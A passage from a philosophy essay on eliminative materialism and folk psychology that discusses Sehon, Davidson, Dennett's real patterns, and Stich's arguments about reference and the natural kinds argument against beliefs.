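In 1998, Scott Sehon agreed with Ramsey, Stich and Garon that if certain connectionist models are correct, mental states are not functionally discrete causes of behaviour. But he argued that the way we ordinarily explain actions does not require those models to be false. He concluded that common sense is not committed to discrete causes, and therefore not committed to a causal account of action at all. The last step assumes that a belief can be a cause only if it is functionally discrete, whereas Egan argued that a belief can be an inner cause without being realised by a discrete structure.

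According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon later defended a teleological account, on which we explain an action by the purpose it serves. For example, we can say that Alice went to her office in order to talk to her assistant without meaning that a desire inside her caused her to go. Sehon thought that if such explanations were causal, they would reduce to physical science. Since they don't, he accepted that their success in explaining human behaviour is a mystery. This is a large concession, because someone who treats beliefs as inner causes can say, at least in outline, why predictions based on them so often come true.

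The word "because" is another difficulty. Egan compares "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded", and sees no reason to think the word works differently in them. Donald Davidson made a related point in 1963. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. If the reason for which she acted is not the one that caused her action, we need some other account of what makes it the reason she acted on.

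A defender of purposes could try to identify Alice's purpose by considering what she would have done in other circumstances. If she went to the office to see her assistant, she would have gone to the library had he been there. But her idle wish to send e-mail might then have become active and caused her to go to the office anyway. So this test can fail in the same way as Clark's test for beliefs.

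As a compromise, Stoutland proposes that many common-sense explanations are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physical science. This fits the way people talk, but if the two senses differ enough, the proposal may not help with Alice's case, where we want to know which of two desires actually made her go.

### Dennett and patterns in behaviour

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a particular belief is an objective question about what is inside her, like whether she has a particular virus. On the second, it depends more on how we interpret her, like whether she has talent or style. Dennett took something from each, holding that beliefs are perfectly objective but that we can discern them only by interpreting behaviour as that of a rational agent.

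Dennett imagined Martians who can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss something unless they noticed that countless other movements would have placed the same order. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. For example, a row of 1,000 digits might repeat 01 throughout, except for ten errors. Giving the rule and listing the ten errors is far shorter than writing out all the digits, so the pattern is real despite the errors. On this view, belief is a pattern of that sort in what people do.

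This is a direct reply to the natural kinds argument. Networks that store the fact that dogs have fur might have no interesting property of their weights in common but still fit one pattern in behaviour, which people could use to make predictions about new cases. The reply also works against the argument from holistic storage, because it denies that beliefs have to be discrete inner states. Stich pointed out that if an account of this kind is right, no discovery about an organism's mechanisms could show that it lacks beliefs, provided that it behaves appropriately.

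But Dennett has to give up some facts that common sense seems to recognise. If two interpretations of a person's behaviour work equally well, he thinks no deeper fact makes one of them correct. On the common-sense view, even if everything Clouseau has done or would do fits both the story about the hotel and the story about the train, he still used one belief, or the other, or both. Dennett has to say there is nothing more to find out. The robot controlled by Martians is also a problem, because its behaviour shows the right pattern. Dennett could reply that the pattern belongs to the Martians and the robot together, but he would then have to consider where the behaviour comes from as well as what it is like.

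It is also unclear how far his view is from eliminativism. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his sketch of an emerging consensus among philosophers who emphasise interpretation. According to the sketch, beliefs and desires do not, strictly speaking, exist, but talk of them is "practically indispensable", and an eliminativist could accept both claims.

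In *Two Contrasts* (1991), a commentary on Churchland and on Ramsey and colleagues, Dennett granted that scientists could in principle overthrow any part of folk psychology, but he expected it to last. He treated it as a craft more than a theory. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of course notes from the University of Hong Kong, compares this craft to everyday physics. People jump back when water runs towards the edge of a table, but stay where they are if the table has a raised rim. They are quick and usually right, though siphons confuse them. Such a skill can survive the refutation of any theory of it. This is a good reason to expect people to keep talking about beliefs, but eliminativists deny only that such talk is true.

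### From a false theory to no beliefs

Suppose that none of these replies works, so that common sense is committed to propositional modularity and human memory lacks it. It still doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Stich and Ravenscroft separate four claims that eliminativists usually make:

1. "Belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken.
3. A mature science of the mind will not refer to beliefs and desires.
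4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

They complain that it is often unclear which of these claims is supposed to support which. They also point out that "folk psychology" has several meanings, and that under some of them it is not a set of statements and so cannot be false. This could be the case if the term refers to whatever inner mechanism enables people to understand each other, and that mechanism turns out to contain no statements.

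To get from the second claim to the fourth, an eliminativist needs an account of when a word in a false theory refers to anything. Stich thought eliminativists usually relied, without saying so, on a description theory of reference. On its simplest version, a word refers to whatever fits all or nearly all of the description given by the theory the word belongs to. If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing. So if beliefs must be functionally discrete, causally active in the right way and so on, and nothing in the brain is like that, there are no beliefs.

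This requirement makes elimination far too easy. Nobody thought common sense was right about everything, and nearly every theory that scientists now accept probably contains some mistakes. If a few mistakes in a theory were enough to show that the things it describes don't exist, we would have to conclude that almost nothing we believe in exists. We can relax the requirement, but then whether there are beliefs depends on how far we relax it. Suppose common sense makes ten claims about beliefs and some state of a network fits seven of them. If a state has to fit at least nine to count as a belief, there are no beliefs, and if five are enough, there are plenty. We could know everything about the network and still not know which number to choose.

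A causal-historical theory has the opposite problem. On this theory, which Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and others developed, someone attaches a word to a thing or a kind of thing, and other people pass the word on. The word still refers to that thing or kind even if later users' beliefs about it are mostly false. Suppose the biblical story of Jonah grew out of exaggerated tales about a real man who was never swallowed by a fish. Then "Jonah" refers to that man, even if someone else did spend three days inside a fish.

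William Lycan's defence of belief relies on a lenient theory of reference, so it is hard to see what could ever show him that there are no beliefs, or no phlogiston. According to Stich's later summary, Ramsey and colleagues wanted a theory stricter than Lycan's but more lenient than the simple description theory.

On Lycan's account, a word introduced for a natural kind might still fail to pick one out. Even then, we need not conclude that the things it was used for don't exist. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, and people still accept that jade exists.

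### Stich's change of mind

A year after the joint paper, Stich decided that looking for a theory of reference between these extremes had been a mistake. Philosophers test theories of reference against people's intuitions about cases such as Jonah's. Stich thought this made sense only if they were trying to describe a largely unconscious theory that guides those intuitions. He saw no reason to expect such a theory to cover every possible case, because folk theories develop to deal with everyday situations and often don't extend beyond them.

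Stich suggested an informal experiment in which people pick a theory they believe and a term central to it. They then imagine scientists replacing the theory's principles, one after another, with incompatible ones, and ask at each stage whether the old term referred to anything. Stich reported that most people who tried this no longer had clear intuitions once the theory was badly wrong.

If that is right, the more successfully eliminativists argue that common sense is wrong about beliefs, the less clear it becomes whether "believes that p" refers to anything. Stich concluded that if eliminativists are right about the faults of common-sense psychology, their main thesis has no determinate truth conditions and so is neither true nor false.

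He admitted that this was an empirical claim and that he didn't have enough data to support it. Some later evidence supports his doubts about a single shared theory of reference. In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich gave students in the United States and Hong Kong stories about proper names, and the American students were more likely to give answers that fit a causal-historical theory. But names are not theoretical terms, so this bears only indirectly on "belief".

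There is also evidence against him, because intuitions about reference are sometimes clear even when a theory is seriously mistaken. Nearly everyone is confident that witches and phlogiston don't exist and that Ptolemy's planets do. Intuitions are less clear in intermediate cases. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Joseph Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen when he wrote about "dephlogisticated air", even though there is no phlogiston. Belief may be an intermediate case too, if common sense is wrong about individual efficacy but right that people have inner states that carry information and guide action.

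Something like Stich's problem remains even if, as one could also object, we don't need a theory of reference to find out what exists, because philosophers don't agree about what would count as finding a belief in a network. Nineteenth-century astronomers used telescopes, not a theory of reference, to look for a planet inside Mercury's orbit, but they agreed about what would count as finding one.

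Stich had a second argument, which applies even if eliminativism has a definite truth value. He thought the causal chains that link "water" to water, "quark" to quarks and a name to a person have little in common except that we find them intuitively acceptable. We could define many other relations between words and things, and under some of them "believes that p" would apply to many people. If ordinary reference is just the relation that happens to fit our intuitions, Stich saw no reason to care whether "believes that p" refers to anything under it.

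### The natural kinds argument without elimination

None of the five steps of the natural kinds argument involves reference, so Stich's doubts don't affect its conclusion. If he is right, the argument supports the third of the four eliminativist claims, for particular beliefs, but not the fourth.

That would still matter to psychologists who test models of memory, because they could no longer group people by what they remember. A theory of reference can't solve this problem, because a word can refer to things that have nothing useful in common. A defender of the category would still have to find a projectable feature that its members share.

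The natural kinds argument matters much less for everyday explanation. Stich and Ravenscroft ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no beliefs or desires, both answers are wrong. But a historian who chooses between them needs there to be a fact about what moved Lincoln. She doesn't need everyone who ever wanted to abolish slavery to form a scientific kind. The argument from holistic storage threatens facts about what moved someone, but the natural kinds argument does not.
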